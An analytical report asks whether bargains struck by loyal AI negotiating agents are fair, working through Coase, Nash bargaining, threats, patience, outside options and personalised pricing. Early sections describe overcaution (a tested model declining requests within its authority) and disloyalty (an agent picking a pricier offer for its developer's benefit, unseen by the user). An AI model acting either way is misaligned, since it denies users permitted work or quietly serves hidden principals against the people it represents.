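# Are agreements struck by loyal AI delegates fair, or do they only ratify existing power?

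## What a loyal AI delegate is and what is claimed for it

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes a goal from someone and works towards it by looking things up, writing messages, filling in forms and making payments. Companies already sell agents that shop and book travel. Some writers expect agents to negotiate as well, mostly with other agents, over prices, contracts and everyday nuisances between neighbours. A loyal AI delegate is an agent that negotiates for only one party, its principal, and tries to get what that party wants. The principal can be a person, a firm or a state.

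The hope is that such delegates would make bargaining take very little time and money, so that people could settle by agreement many conflicts they now leave to regulators or simply put up with, and everyone who signs would gain. The objection is that bargaining favors whoever would lose least by walking away. If that is right, the stronger party's faithful delegate will press this advantage, the weaker party's will accept the best terms it can get, and their contracts will be efficient but reproduce existing inequalities.

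### Loyalty, and why to grant it

The idea of loyalty comes from the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives an example of disloyalty. A user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and picks the $450 offer because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. The user may never find out that the agent passed over a cheaper offer, because the price she paid was within her limit.

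In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) tried to define loyalty as behaviour a tester can check, such as whether a vendor's payment influenced a recommendation. He wrote an agent's duties as a contract, applied it to gpt-4o-mini (a small, older OpenAI model), and ran 47 scenarios. A second language model judged the responses and passed 33 of the 40 consumer ones and all 7 business ones. The failure he highlights is that the model was overcautious and declined requests within its authority. But the check for vendor influence applied to only three scenarios, so the results are weak evidence on the $450 problem.

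Providers do not promise loyalty either. Greenwood read the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found none that accepts such a duty. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) points out that developers train models to rank the deploying business's instructions above the user's. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) gives the example of Amazon, which does not tell users how its shopping agent weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests an agent may quietly serve. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in the US Senate in July 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). His office (2026) says the bill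 would require consumer agents to act in their users' best interests.

So real agents may well serve a hidden employer as well as the person they represent. But the objection about power, if it holds at all, also holds for delegates that serve only that person. If perfectly loyal delegates still produce unfair agreements, no duty of loyalty will fix the problem. The rest of this report therefore assumes that delegates are loyal.

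### Coase's bargain

The optimistic argument starts with the economist Ronald Coase. When a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, most economists of his day wanted to make the owner pay damages, tax the smoke or move the factory. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that protecting the neighbours also harms the factory. He thought the problem was to decide which harm is worth avoiding, and that the parties could often do this themselves.

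Coase's example is a farmer whose neighbour keeps cattle. The farmer spends $10 to grow a crop worth $12, and so earns $2. The cattle trample $3 worth of the crop, and the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage. Both would gain if the cattle-raiser instead paid the farmer more than $2 but less than $3 to leave the field fallow, so there is "room for a mutually satisfactory bargain".

Then he reverses the law. Suppose a third steer destroys an extra $3 of crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable, keeping that steer costs him $3 in damages. If he is not liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to get rid of it, so keeping it costs him the $3 he turned down. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it brings in more than $3, so the herd ends up the same size under both laws and only who pays whom changes.

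Coase's better-known qualification is that his argument assumes bargaining costs nothing, which he called "a very unrealistic assumption". He also wrote, in a qualification that gets less attention, that where a range of payments would suit both sides, the actual payment depends on how shrewd each is as a bargainer and merely shifts income from one to the other. Coase could set this aside because he wanted to know how to get the most value out of the land, but anyone asking whether the bargain is fair has to address it.

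### The factory and the village

A version of Coase's smoky factory example makes the terms precise. A factory stands upwind of a village. If the two agree on filters, working hours and compensation, the arrangement is worth 100 in total, which they can divide however they like. Otherwise, the factory gets 60 and the village gets 10.

The pair (60, 10) is the *threat point*, which is what each side gets if the talks fail, including the effect of any threats either side carries out. The *surplus* is what agreement adds, here 100 − (60 + 10) = 30. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off, measured from a stated starting point. Starting from (60, 10), any division of the 100 that gives the factory at least 60 and the village at least 10 is a Pareto improvement, so the factory can get anything from 60 to 90.

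Threats can move the threat point. Coase noticed that a cattle-raiser might profit from keeping a larger herd than he really wants, so that the farmer will pay him more to reduce it. Coase set such manoeuvres aside as preliminaries because they do not change the final size of the herd, but they do change the payment. A factory could likewise emit extra smoke so that its neighbours will pay it more to cut back.

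An *outside option* is what a side can get by leaving the talks for good and dealing with someone else. The factory might find another valley whose residents ask for less, but the village cannot move and probably cannot find another factory.

An *entitlement* is a legal right that a party holds before bargaining begins. The figures 60 and 10 apply if the factory is allowed to emit smoke until someone pays it to stop. If the village had a right to clean air instead, the 60 would fall and the 10 would rise, but the 100 would stay the same if Coase is right. He was clear that someone has to settle these rights first, because without them there is nothing to trade.

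That leaves *transaction costs*, the costs of finding a partner, negotiating, and enforcing the agreement. Suppose measuring the smoke, paying lawyers and getting every household to sign would cost 35. Nobody will spend 35 to create 30 in value, so the factory keeps emitting smoke and both sides miss a deal that would have benefited them. If the cost fell to 1, the deal would go through.

### A personal advocate for everyone

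In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier argues that AI agents could remove most of the transaction costs that have prevented Coase's bargains in practice. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines everyone having a personal AI advocate, "a fiduciary extension of yourself", that has detailed information about its principal's preferences and can negotiate with millions of other agents at once.

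Krier's main example is a street where a child has asthma. The family's agent broadcasts a high price for diesel trucks to enter. A delivery truck's agent works out whether it is cheaper to pay the family and the neighbours or to take another route. If a woman on the street goes into labour and needs the fastest route to hospital, the agents drop the price to zero or below and clear the road. Krier thinks no regulator could write a rule this specific, because no regulator knows which house the child lives in or which trips are urgent. A blanket ban would apply in the same way whether the harm was trivial or unbearable.

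In its strongest form, the claim is that people forgo a huge number of mutually beneficial agreements because arranging them costs more than the agreements are worth, and that delegates would make arranging them almost free. Since each agreement would be voluntary, and a loyal delegate would not sign one that left its principal worse off than refusing, both sides would gain from every agreement. In the village, households that could never afford an engineer and a lawyer each would have the equivalent of both, and the 30 would no longer go to waste. Krier still wants courts to enforce the contracts and the state to forbid catastrophic risks outright, and he would decide some community questions by equal votes instead of money. He also has proposals for people who could not afford a good agent, and he leaves the choice of starting rights to democratic politics.

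It's an attractive picture, and I can see why economists have taken up the same theme.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, also expect agents to cut the costs of search, communication and contracting dramatically. But they expect new frictions too, such as congestion and obscured prices, and say the net effect on welfare is an empirical question.

Two steps in Krier's argument need more support than he gives them. First, he relies on competition to keep agents loyal, because users will drop a bad agent for a better one. But the shopper who paid $450 has no reason to switch, because she never saw the $425 offer. Second, the truck's operator pays the family only because the example gives the street's residents a right to charge. If the operator had a right to use the street for free, the parents of a child with asthma would have to pay for the truck to go around.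 Either deal would be voluntary and a Pareto improvement on its own starting point.

### A supporter's concession

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) argues for compromise using the example of two factions racing to control the first artificial general intelligence. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering in them. The winner gets an outcome it values at 100, and the loser gets 0. With even odds, each side can expect 50 from the race. If they instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the ones the ecologists care about least, Tomasik guesses that both sides might value the result at about 60, and they would get it for certain.

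He then concedes the objection's premise. He writes that people intuitively think fairness and democracy require giving everyone an equal say, but "compromise bargains are necessarily weighted by power". He dislikes this but sees no way around it.

The reason is simple arithmetic. No faction will accept less than it expects to get by fighting. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, any deal must be worth at least 80 to them, while the welfarists will consider anything above 20. Power has done its work before anyone makes an offer. The same goes for the factory, whose loyal delegate must turn down an equal division of the 100, because 50 is less than the 60 its principal gets by walking out. (A factory owner who happens to care about fairness could instruct the delegate otherwise, and the delegate would still be loyal.)

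None of this refutes Tomasik's case for compromise, since a village with 11 is better off than one with 10. His concession means only that terms aren't necessarily fair just because both sides gained.

### Efficient, beneficial, fair

People often make that move without noticing, since they use the word "good" for three separate properties of an agreement. An agreement is efficient if no other available arrangement would make one side better off without costing the other. It is mutually beneficial if each side does better than at the threat point. Whether it is fair is a further matter. The first two come apart easily:

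| Outcome | Factory | Village | Efficient? | Do both gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 60 | 10 | No | No |
| Cheap filter only | 65 | 15 | No | Yes |
| Full agreement, nearly all the gain to the factory | 89 | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| Full agreement, equal division | 50 | 50 | Yes | No, the factory loses 10 |

These numbers don't show which outcomes are fair. Someone who thinks the 60 and the 10 are legitimate will judge the last two rows differently from someone who thinks the factory never had a right to fill the village with smoke. If Krier's argument works, it establishes the first two properties, but it needs a further premise about the starting point to establish the third.

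### Measuring loyalty and cooperation

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) defines loyalty and cooperation mathematically, so that both can be measured. A delegation game consists of two games with the same moves, which machines choose on behalf of humans. The payoffs in the first game are what each outcome is worth to the machines, and the payoffs in the second are what it is worth to the humans.

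Loyalty is defined as individual alignment, which measures how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. Both sets of preferences are rescaled so that only their pattern matters, and the agent scores 1 − *d*/2, where *d* is the distance between them. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0. A separate score for individual capability measures how well an agent pursues its own preferences, based on where its reply to the other agents falls between the worst available and the best.

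Two more scores concern the agents as a group. Collective alignment measures how close their preferences are to a shared concern for total welfare. Collective capability measures how far they get from the worst outcome that self-interested play could produce towards the highest total welfare available. In simulations with randomly generated games, the principals' welfare rose with each of the four scores.

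Their opening example shows why loyalty alone is not enough. Two self-driving cars each choose between the motorway, worth 6, and the seafront road, worth 2. Congestion reduces the value for each car by 3 if both take the motorway and by 2 if both take the seafront road. Suppose the cars are perfectly loyal, so these are also the passengers' values. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If one had taken the seafront road, the total would have been 8 instead of 6.

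But the 8 is split unevenly. One passenger gets 6 and the other gets 2, which leaves her worse off than in the traffic jam, where she had 3. By the paper's measure this is perfect cooperation, and it scores the same as taking turns, which would give each passenger an average of 4.

Sourbut and colleagues define welfare as the average of the players' payoffs, so every full division of the 100 between the factory and the village scores 50, whether the village receives 50, 11 or nothing. Their central result also ignores how the gains are divided. If the agents are perfectly loyal and perfectly capable, alone and together, the outcome is Pareto-optimal for the principals, meaning that no one can gain further without someone else losing. Such an outcome is efficient, but this doesn't guarantee that both sides beat their threat point, let alone that the terms are fair.

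The paper acknowledges this in an appendix, which leaves unspecified how agents trade one principal's gains against another's and suggests that the principals' own instructions might settle it, "whether or not they are fair". The paper adds that its concepts do not depend heavily on using the average, so a user of the framework could substitute a measure that gives extra weight to the village. The concern for the village would then come from whoever chose the measure, and a delegate loyal only to the factory would have no reason to adopt it.

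## What bargaining theory says about who gets what

Every full agreement that gives the factory between 60 and 90 is efficient and leaves neither side worse off, so neither property helps predict where in that range the factory and the village will settle. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) recount in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that economists for years attributed the outcome to a vague notion of bargaining ability. The mathematician John Nash thought theory could do better, and most later work starts from his solution.

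### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two highly rational bargainers who know each other's preferences and have equal skill. He represented each bargainer's preferences with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. The function also covers gambles, so an even chance of an outcome worth 10 or one worth 0 has a utility of 5. For now, we assume that money measures utility, so one more unit of money is worth as much to the village when it has 10 as when it has 90.

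Nash did not model the haggling. He set out conditions that its result should meet:

- Efficiency: the two sides do not settle on an outcome if another available one is better for both.
- Symmetry: if their positions are interchangeable, they gain equally. This is where the assumption of equal skill comes in.
- Irrelevant alternatives: if they would choose some outcome from a long list, they would still choose it after someone crossed off options they were going to reject anyway.
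- Scale: utility has no natural unit, so measuring one side's utility in different units does not change the agreement.

Efficiency and symmetry are enough to determine the split between the factory and the village. Each side's gain is what it gets above its threat point, which is 60 for the factory and 10 for the village. The two gains can add up to at most 30, and any possible division of them would still be possible if the two sides swapped gains. Their positions are therefore interchangeable, so symmetry requires them to gain equally. Efficiency requires them to use the whole 30, so each gains 15. The factory gets 75 and the village 25.

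Many bargains are less tidy, for example when the sides can only swap goods that don't divide. Nash proved that exactly one outcome still meets all the conditions, and it is the one with the largest product of gains. In the example, if *x* is the factory's payoff, the product is

(*x* − 60) × (90 − *x*).

At 75 the product is 15 × 15 = 225. At 80 it is 20 × 10 = 200, and at 89, where the factory takes nearly everything, it is 29 × 1 = 29.

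The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that the outcome with the largest product gives each side a gain of exactly 1. The two gains then add up to at most 2 in every available outcome. The next step is to add hypothetical outcomes until the set is symmetric, still with no total above 2. In this larger set, efficiency and symmetry require a gain of 1 each. When the hypothetical outcomes are removed, that solution is still available, so the condition on irrelevant alternatives means it remains the solution.

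In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack swap belongings such as a book, a pen and a knife. When they can only barter, the trade that maximizes the product of their utility gains gives Bill 12 and Jack 5. The theory never compares one person's utility with another's, so these numbers don't show that Bill did better. If they can also pay each other, and money measures utility for both, they can create a total gain of 18, and each gains 9. The factory and the village can also pay each other, which is why their gains are equal in money.

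Equal gains leave the absolute gap between the factory and the village unchanged. The factory was 50 ahead before the agreement (60 to 10) and is still 50 ahead after it (75 to 25). The village's share of the total rises from 14% (10 out of 70) to 25%, so whether the agreement counts as progress depends on whether one cares about relative shares or the absolute gap.

The relative improvement also depends on how much there is to gain. If the agreement were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the same rule would give the factory 525 and the village 475. The factory would still be 50 ahead, but few people would care. This is probably the formula's best support for optimists like Krier. If delegates enable agreements worth far more than what people have now, starting inequalities matter much less, as long as the parties are equally good at bargaining and the poorer one is not too desperate.

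### Need and skill

Poor parties usually are more desperate. A common way to represent this is logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of money is worth the same amount. For the village, going from 10 to 20 then matters as much as going from 40 to 80 would matter to the factory. Nash's product becomes

(ln *x* − ln 60) × (ln(100 − *x*) − ln 10),

and it is largest when the factory gets about 77 and the village about 23.

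To see why the split moves, start with 75 units for the factory and 25 for the village, then shift 2 units to the factory. The village's utility gain from the deal falls by about 9%, because it keeps the units that took it from 10 towards 20, which did most of the good. The factory's gain rises by about 12%, so the product of the two gains rises. Like any bargainer who cares far more about getting some deal than about getting the last few units, the village concedes.

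The worse the village's starting position, the more its need reduces what it gets. If it would have only 1 without an agreement, it would get about 20 with linear utility but only about 13 with logarithmic utility, a gap of about seven units instead of two. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In that model, each side chooses how tough to be, and being tougher raises the risk that the talks break down. The more risk-averse side gets the smaller share.

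Differences in skill are easier to add. Drop the symmetry condition and give each side a *bargaining weight*, the fraction of the surplus it captures through skill, patience or a better delegate. The sides then maximise

(*x* − 60)^*w* × (90 − *x*)^(1 − *w*),

where *w* is the factory's weight. If the factory's delegate is good enough to earn it a weight of 0.7, it captures 21 of the 30 and the village captures 9, so they finish with 81 and 19. The 0.7 is only an illustration, and simulated negotiations between stronger and weaker models give a better idea of realistic values.

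Negotiating skill can do little for the village. If it hired the best negotiator imaginable and got a weight of 1, it would take the whole surplus and finish with 40. The village can't get more than that while the factory can count on 60 without it.

### Threats that nobody carries out

Nash's 1950 paper covers only cases in which neither side can affect the other without its consent, which excludes a factory that fills a village with smoke. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends the theory to include threats and assumes that the sides can enforce whatever they agree to. Each side first commits to what it will do if the talks fail. Those commitments set the threat point, and the two sides then bargain from there as in the 1950 theory.

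Suppose the factory threatens to burn a dirtier fuel unless the village signs. This would cut the village from 10 to 0 and the factory from 60 to 58. The new threat point is (58, 0), so the surplus is 42 and each side gains 21. The factory gets 79 and the village gets 21.

The factory never burns the dirty fuel, but the village gave up 4 units because of the threat to burn it. An outsider who saw only the contract would find nothing wrong with it, because both sides signed voluntarily and both did better than the original 60 and 10, and better than they would have if the factory had carried out its threat.

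When utility is money, the factory gets half of the total plus half the amount by which its threat payoff exceeds the village's. Its threat would cost the factory 2 and the village 10, so making it widens that gap by 8 and raises the factory's payoff by 4. A threat is therefore worth making whenever it would hurt the other side more than the side making it. This does not depend on the details of Nash's model. According to *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013), all the major theories of threats give the same answer when two players know each other's payoffs and can make side payments. The paper separates such a game into a cooperative part, which here gives each side 50, and a competitive part, which here moves 29 from the village to the factory.

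Poor parties can make threats too. Suppose the villagers can block the only road to the factory. The factory would lose 15 and the village 3. If both sides make their threats, the threat point is (43, −3), and they settle at 73 for the factory and 27 for the village. The village does better than it did with no threats, because its blockade hurts the factory much more than it hurts the village. So in this theory, parties gain from being able to harm the other side at little loss to themselves, and wealth is only one source of that ability.

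All of this requires the other side to believe the threat. If the talks failed, the factory would lose 2 by burning the dirty fuel, so it would have no reason to do it. Nash avoids this problem by making threats binding. Binmore and colleagues are wary of that step, following the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued with many examples that people find it very hard to commit themselves irreversibly. Without binding threats, the prediction becomes much less definite. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the two sides keep affecting each other's payoffs while they disagree, and found that several different outcomes can be stable.

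### Patience

Haggling takes time, and some people can wait longer than others. Ariel Rubinstein built a theory on this in 1982, and Binmore and colleagues explain it in detail. One side proposes a division. The other side can accept, which ends the bargaining, or refuse and make its own proposal after a delay. The two sides can go on trading proposals forever, and neither receives anything until they agree. A threat counts only if the side making it would want to carry it out when the time came.

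Each side accepts any offer worth at least as much as refusing and making the next proposal. Let δ_F be the fraction of a payment's value that the factory keeps after one round of delay, and δ_V the same for the village. Let *x* be the share that the factory gets when it proposes, and *y* the share that the village gets when it proposes. Each side offers the other just enough to prevent a refusal:

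1 − *x* = δ_V × *y*

1 − *y* = δ_F × *x*

Solving these gives *x* = (1 − δ_V) / (1 − δ_F δ_V). The prospect of delay determines the split, even though the other side accepts the first offer at once because it already meets this condition.

Suppose the factory discounts the future at 5% a year and the village at 15%. If they can make only one offer a year, the factory gets about 77% when it goes first and about 73% when the village does. As offers become more frequent, the advantage of going first disappears and the factory's share approaches

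*r*_V / (*r*_F + *r*_V),

where the *r*'s are the two discount rates. That is 15 / (5 + 15), or 75%, which leaves 25% for the village. In Nash's terms, the factory's patience has earned it a bargaining weight of 0.75.

These shares match Nash's 75 and 25 only by coincidence. They apply to whatever the sides are bargaining over. If neither side earns anything until they agree, that is the full 100. But if the factory keeps earning at a rate of 60 during the dispute and the village at a rate of 10, they are bargaining only over the extra 30 that an agreement would bring. The factory then gets 82.5 and the village 17.5. For wage talks during a strike, Binmore and colleagues likewise recommend taking what each side receives during the strike as the starting point.

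Delay can also cost each side a fixed amount per round, whatever the sum at stake. Suppose that each round costs the factory 1 and the village 2. If the factory makes the first offer, it gets everything. If the village makes the first offer, it keeps only 1. A small difference in running costs decides almost the whole outcome. That seems too extreme to take literally, but a side that pays much more than the other to keep its delegate negotiating could still do badly.

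AI delegates would not make everyone equally patient, even though they don't get bored or need breaks. The 15% reflects the village's own circumstances. If families there have medical bills due this month, money next year is worth much less to them, and a loyal delegate has to take that into account. It could hold out for longer only by ignoring what its principal needs.

Sometimes people settle because they fear the talks will collapse. Binmore and colleagues also show that if neither side minds waiting but each refusal carries a small chance of ending the talks for good, the result approaches Nash's equal division of the surplus as that chance shrinks to zero. So 75 and 25 is the right prediction when the two sides would get 60 and 10 after a breakdown that neither chose.

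### When the alternative is to leave

The prediction changes if 60 and 10 are outside options, which a side gets only by leaving. Suppose a court has shut the factory until the dispute ends, and the village lives off factory wages, so neither side earns anything during a standstill. The factory could earn 60 by moving to another valley, and the village could earn 10 by renting the site to someone else.

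If neither side had any other option and both were equally patient, they would divide the 100 equally. The village's option of 10 doesn't change this, because the factory knows the village would never give up 50 to take 10. The factory's option of 60 does, because the factory would leave rather than accept 50. The village therefore has to offer the factory 60, but no more, since the factory has no better option, and the village keeps 40.

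In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) criticised economists for treating outside options as the threat point in Nash's formula. Their analysis implies that an outside option affects the deal only if the bargainer would otherwise leave and take it. They tested both approaches in an experiment and report that theirs predicted well compared with the conventional one.

The same 60 and 10 can thus leave the village with 25 or with 40. In one case the two sides share the surplus equally, and in the other the village gets all of it. The two cases also respond differently when someone's alternatives change:

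| Alternatives (factory, village) | Split if these follow a breakdown | Split if a side gets them only by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 10 | 75 and 25 | 60 and 40 |
| 60 and 30 | 65 and 35 | 60 and 40 |
| 40 and 10 | 65 and 35 | 50 and 50 |

Anyone who wants to help the village by improving its alternatives has to know which case applies. Raising the value of its alternative from 10 to 30 gets the village another 10 in the first case and nothing in the second. In the second case, an income during the standstill would help, because the village could then afford to hold out.

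It also means that being able to sit through a long dispute can help the factory a great deal in bargaining, while a good alternative that it would never actually use may not help at all. The objection about power, that bargaining rewards whoever can most easily walk away, is therefore too simple.

These results are sensitive to small changes in the rules, though. In the model a side can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always gets a last chance to save the deal. Avner Shaked changed this so that a side can leave when the other refuses its offer, which he thought fitted markets where people close binding deals quickly over the telephone. A bargainer can then threaten to leave if its offer is refused, and the other side believes the threat in some equilibria but not in others. Binmore and colleagues cite this as a sign of the theory's sensitivity, and they find it "worrying"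 that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached very different conclusions about outside options with a slightly different model.

A similar distinction applies to larger groups, where some members can threaten to make a separate deal. In the theory of Ray and Vohra (2024), such a threat sets a minimum that the agreement has to meet but, unlike a better threat point, does not raise the point from which everyone counts their gains.

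### What AI delegates change

If everyone had a good delegate, the bargaining weights would move closer together. In the example, going from a weight of 0.7 for the factory to equal weights raises what the village gets from 19 to 25, an increase of nearly a third. But if the factory can buy a better delegate than the village can, the weights would shift toward the factory and the village would get less.

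Faster bargaining lowers the cost of reaching agreement, but it does not favour the less patient side. Rubinstein's formula depends only on the ratio of the two discount rates, so the village still gets 25% of the sum whether each offer takes a second or a month. Very fast bargaining could also undermine the formula. Binmore and colleagues note that if money can be divided only into whole cents, and a round of delay costs less than one cent, then any division can be an equilibrium. They thought this unlikely to matter in practice. It could matter when machines bargain, because at a discount rate of 5% a year, delaying a million-dollar deal by one second costs about a sixth of a cent.

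Adding more parties has a similar effect. If three bargainers must all agree and a round of delay reduces the value of a deal by no more than half, every possible division is an equilibrium. Krier's street has a truck and dozens of households, far too many parties for these models to give a definite answer.

When many outcomes are stable, the one people reach depends on what they expect of each other, and they can expect unequal treatment. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (Kamp and Fish, 2025) models a job market where all candidates are equally good and nobody starts with more bargaining power. Firms and candidates take turns making offers, and after a refusal either can leave, at a cost, to look for another match. Even so, one group of candidates can earn less than another in equilibrium. Each group's pay depends on a shared expectation about what its members would accept elsewhere,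 and once everyone holds that expectation, nobody gains by acting differently. Kamp and Fish also show that, in a simplified two-player game, a standard learning algorithm can settle on an unequal division, depending on where it starts and how it breaks ties. This does not establish how often unequal outcomes would occur, but it does mean that equally capable delegates in equal positions would not guarantee equal terms.

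Nash assumed that bargainers know each other's preferences, which real people seldom do. Economists often blame failed negotiations on this lack of knowledge, so delegates that could establish what each side wants might save many deals. But the village might prefer to keep some of this private, because a factory that does not know how badly the village needs the money cannot take full advantage of that need.

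A more loyal delegate can benefit the other side. In *Delegated Bargaining*, Kosterina (2020) studied a principal who does not know what an agreement will cost her and can send a delegate who does know but has somewhat different interests. The opponent makes all the offers, as Kosterina thinks powerful countries often do. A delegate can get the principal better terms, but only early in the talks. When the talks involve delay, the opponent does better as the delegate's interests move closer to the principal's. This is a reason not to assume that more loyalty always strengthens the weaker side's bargaining position, though it does not show that the principal loses from having a loyal delegate, and the result may not hold in a model where both sides make offers.

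I worry most that software could make threats more credible, because this is the one place where it could remove a limit that has protected people. A factory owner who says he will poison the village at his own expense may be bluffing. If he could hand the decision to a program he cannot overrule, and prove this to the village, the threat would become credible and the village would get 21 instead of 25. The village could do the same with its blockade. When both sides can commit, they may also commit to incompatible demands. If the factory insists on 85 and the village insists on 30, there is no deal and they are back at 60 and 10. Binmore and colleagues describe a model by Vincent Crawford in which a side can back down but suffers a penalty for doing so, and raising the penalty does not necessarily make a deadlock less likely.

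Delegates would not change how much money the village has, how urgently it needs more, whether the factory can move to another valley, or how much damage each side can do to the other. These facts determine the shape of the utility functions, the discount rates, the outside options and the threat point. A loyal delegate takes all of them from its principal's situation, which is why Tomasik saw no way to avoid weighting compromises by power.

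None of these economists claims that the resulting split is just. By "fair bargains", Nash meant bargains that two rational people might agree on, and he justified equal gains on the grounds that both people were equally skilled at bargaining. Binmore and colleagues list "What is a just agreement?" among the questions to which their theory has "only peripheral relevance". The calculations take the 60 and the 10 as given, so the split would be the same even if the factory's owner had stolen the land under it from the village.

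## How slow and costly bargaining can protect the weaker side

Coase and Krier treat the cost of bargaining as a loss to everyone. It was a loss for the factory and the village, because bargaining would have cost 35 and the deal was worth only 30. But high costs can also stop the factory from finding out how badly each household needs money, or from making a separate demand of each one, and delegates could lower those costs too.

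### What a seller doesn't know

Suppose only one company sells a certain download, which costs nothing to produce. Its potential customers value it at anything from 0 to 100, in equal numbers at every level. The company can't tell them apart, so it sets one price. At a price *p* it earns, per potential customer,

*p* × (100 − *p*) / 100,

which is highest at 50. Half of the customers buy, so the company earns 25 per potential customer. The buyers value the download at 75 on average and pay 50, so they gain 25 each, or 12.5 averaged over all potential customers. The total gain is 37.5.

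If the company now gets an agent that learns exactly what each customer would pay, the agent charges each of them slightly less than that, and everyone buys. The total gain rises to 50, the highest possible, and the company takes almost all of it. Every sale is voluntary and the outcome is efficient, but the customers lose the 12.5 they gained when the company didn't know what each of them would pay.

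Under the single price, someone who values the download at 90 pays only 50 because the company doesn't want to lose people who would pay at most 50 or 60. Customers who could easily do without the product keep the price down for those who couldn't, but only until the company can deal with each customer separately.

A little knowledge can help both sides, though. If the company can tell only whether a customer's value is above or below 50, it does best to keep charging 50 to the upper group and to offer the lower group a price of 25. Nobody pays more than before, and people with values between 25 and 50 can now buy. The customers start to lose when the company learns more than that:

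| What the company knows about each customer | Customers' average gain | Company's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| Above or below 50 | 15.6 | 31.3 | 46.9 |
| Which quarter of the range | 10.2 | 39.1 | 49.2 |
| Exact value | 0 | 50 | 50 |

All of this assumes a monopoly. If a second company sold the same download, the two would undercut each other until the price was close to zero, and customers would keep nearly the whole 50 no matter how much the companies knew about them.

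Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make it easier for sellers to personalise prices, because people will tell their agents what they want and some of that information will reach sellers. They also expect agents to withhold information to get better prices, as a loyal delegate should. Withholding may not be enough if the seller can learn the same things from the customer's behaviour.

### Personalised prices so far

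Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025) studied documents from six firms that supply pricing tools or advice, including Mastercard and McKinsey. Together the firms had at least 250 clients. Some tools record how far down a page a shopper scrolls or which product name she highlights with her mouse. In one example, a retailer sees a shopper choose fast delivery for infant formula and infers that she is a rushed parent who cares less about price. She is like the customer with a value of 90, whose value is high because she is in trouble rather than because she is rich.

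Several firms claimed the tools they sell raise clients' revenue by 2–5% and profit margins by 1–4%. Most of the staff's examples are hypothetical, and the staff reached no definite finding about the effect on prices. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, complained that the outgoing majority had rushed out the summaries after only a couple of months of collecting documents.

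Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), a joint project with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, tested prices directly. In five tests in September 2025, volunteers put the same 18 to 20 groceries into their carts on Instacart, an American grocery delivery platform, for the same store at the same time. Of 437 participants, 193 sent usable screenshots. Instacart showed different shoppers different prices for 74% of the items, and on those items the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. Basket totals differed by about 7%.

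Groundwork Collaborative calculated that this could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, but only if the family consistently got the highest prices instead of the lowest. The researchers found no meaningful link between the prices and a shopper's age, race, gender or income, and Instacart said it assigned shoppers to prices at random. The researchers' tests showed that Instacart was experimenting on customers, which can reveal what people in general will pay, but did not show that it charged anyone more because of who they were. According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, the company ended the price tests on December 22, 2025, but still lets retailers and brands test discounts.

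Some legislators have since decided that sellers should not use what they know about their customers to set prices. In July 2026 New Jersey became the third US state to restrict grocery prices based on personal data, according to Mondaq's *New Jersey Enacts First-In-The-Nation Private Right Of Action For Surveillance Pricing*. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, reports that the New York City Council passed a broader ban in November by 44 votes to 5. The ban still allows "bona fide discounts and rewards", so its effect depends heavily on how courts read that phrase. If a company can set a list price of 100 and then discount it for each customer to the most she would pay, the result is the same as setting personal prices.

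The FTC has proposed a milder rule that would require businesses to disclose when a price is personalised, on what basis, and from which types of data, according to Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement On Personalized Pricing*. Disclosure helps customers who can shop elsewhere, but the monopolist's customers would still pay the high price after learning the reason for it.

### Insurance that depends on ignorance

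In the download example, better information at least increases the total, but with insurance it can leave everyone worse off, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971.

Suppose every family in the village has 100, and one family in ten will fall ill next year at a cost of 50. As long as nobody knows which families will fall ill, each can pay an insurance premium of 5 and end the year with 95, whether or not it falls ill. Now suppose a free and perfectly accurate test shows who will fall ill. An insurer would charge those families the full 50, and the healthy families would stop buying insurance. Nine families in ten would end the year with 100, and one would end with 50.

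The average is still 95. But with the logarithmic utility used earlier, a one-in-ten chance of ending with 50 and otherwise 100 is only as good as a certain 93.3. So before the test, every family would prefer that nobody take it. Free bargaining can't fix this afterwards, because healthy families no longer have a reason to pay in. The families could have avoided the loss by signing long-term contracts before the test existed.

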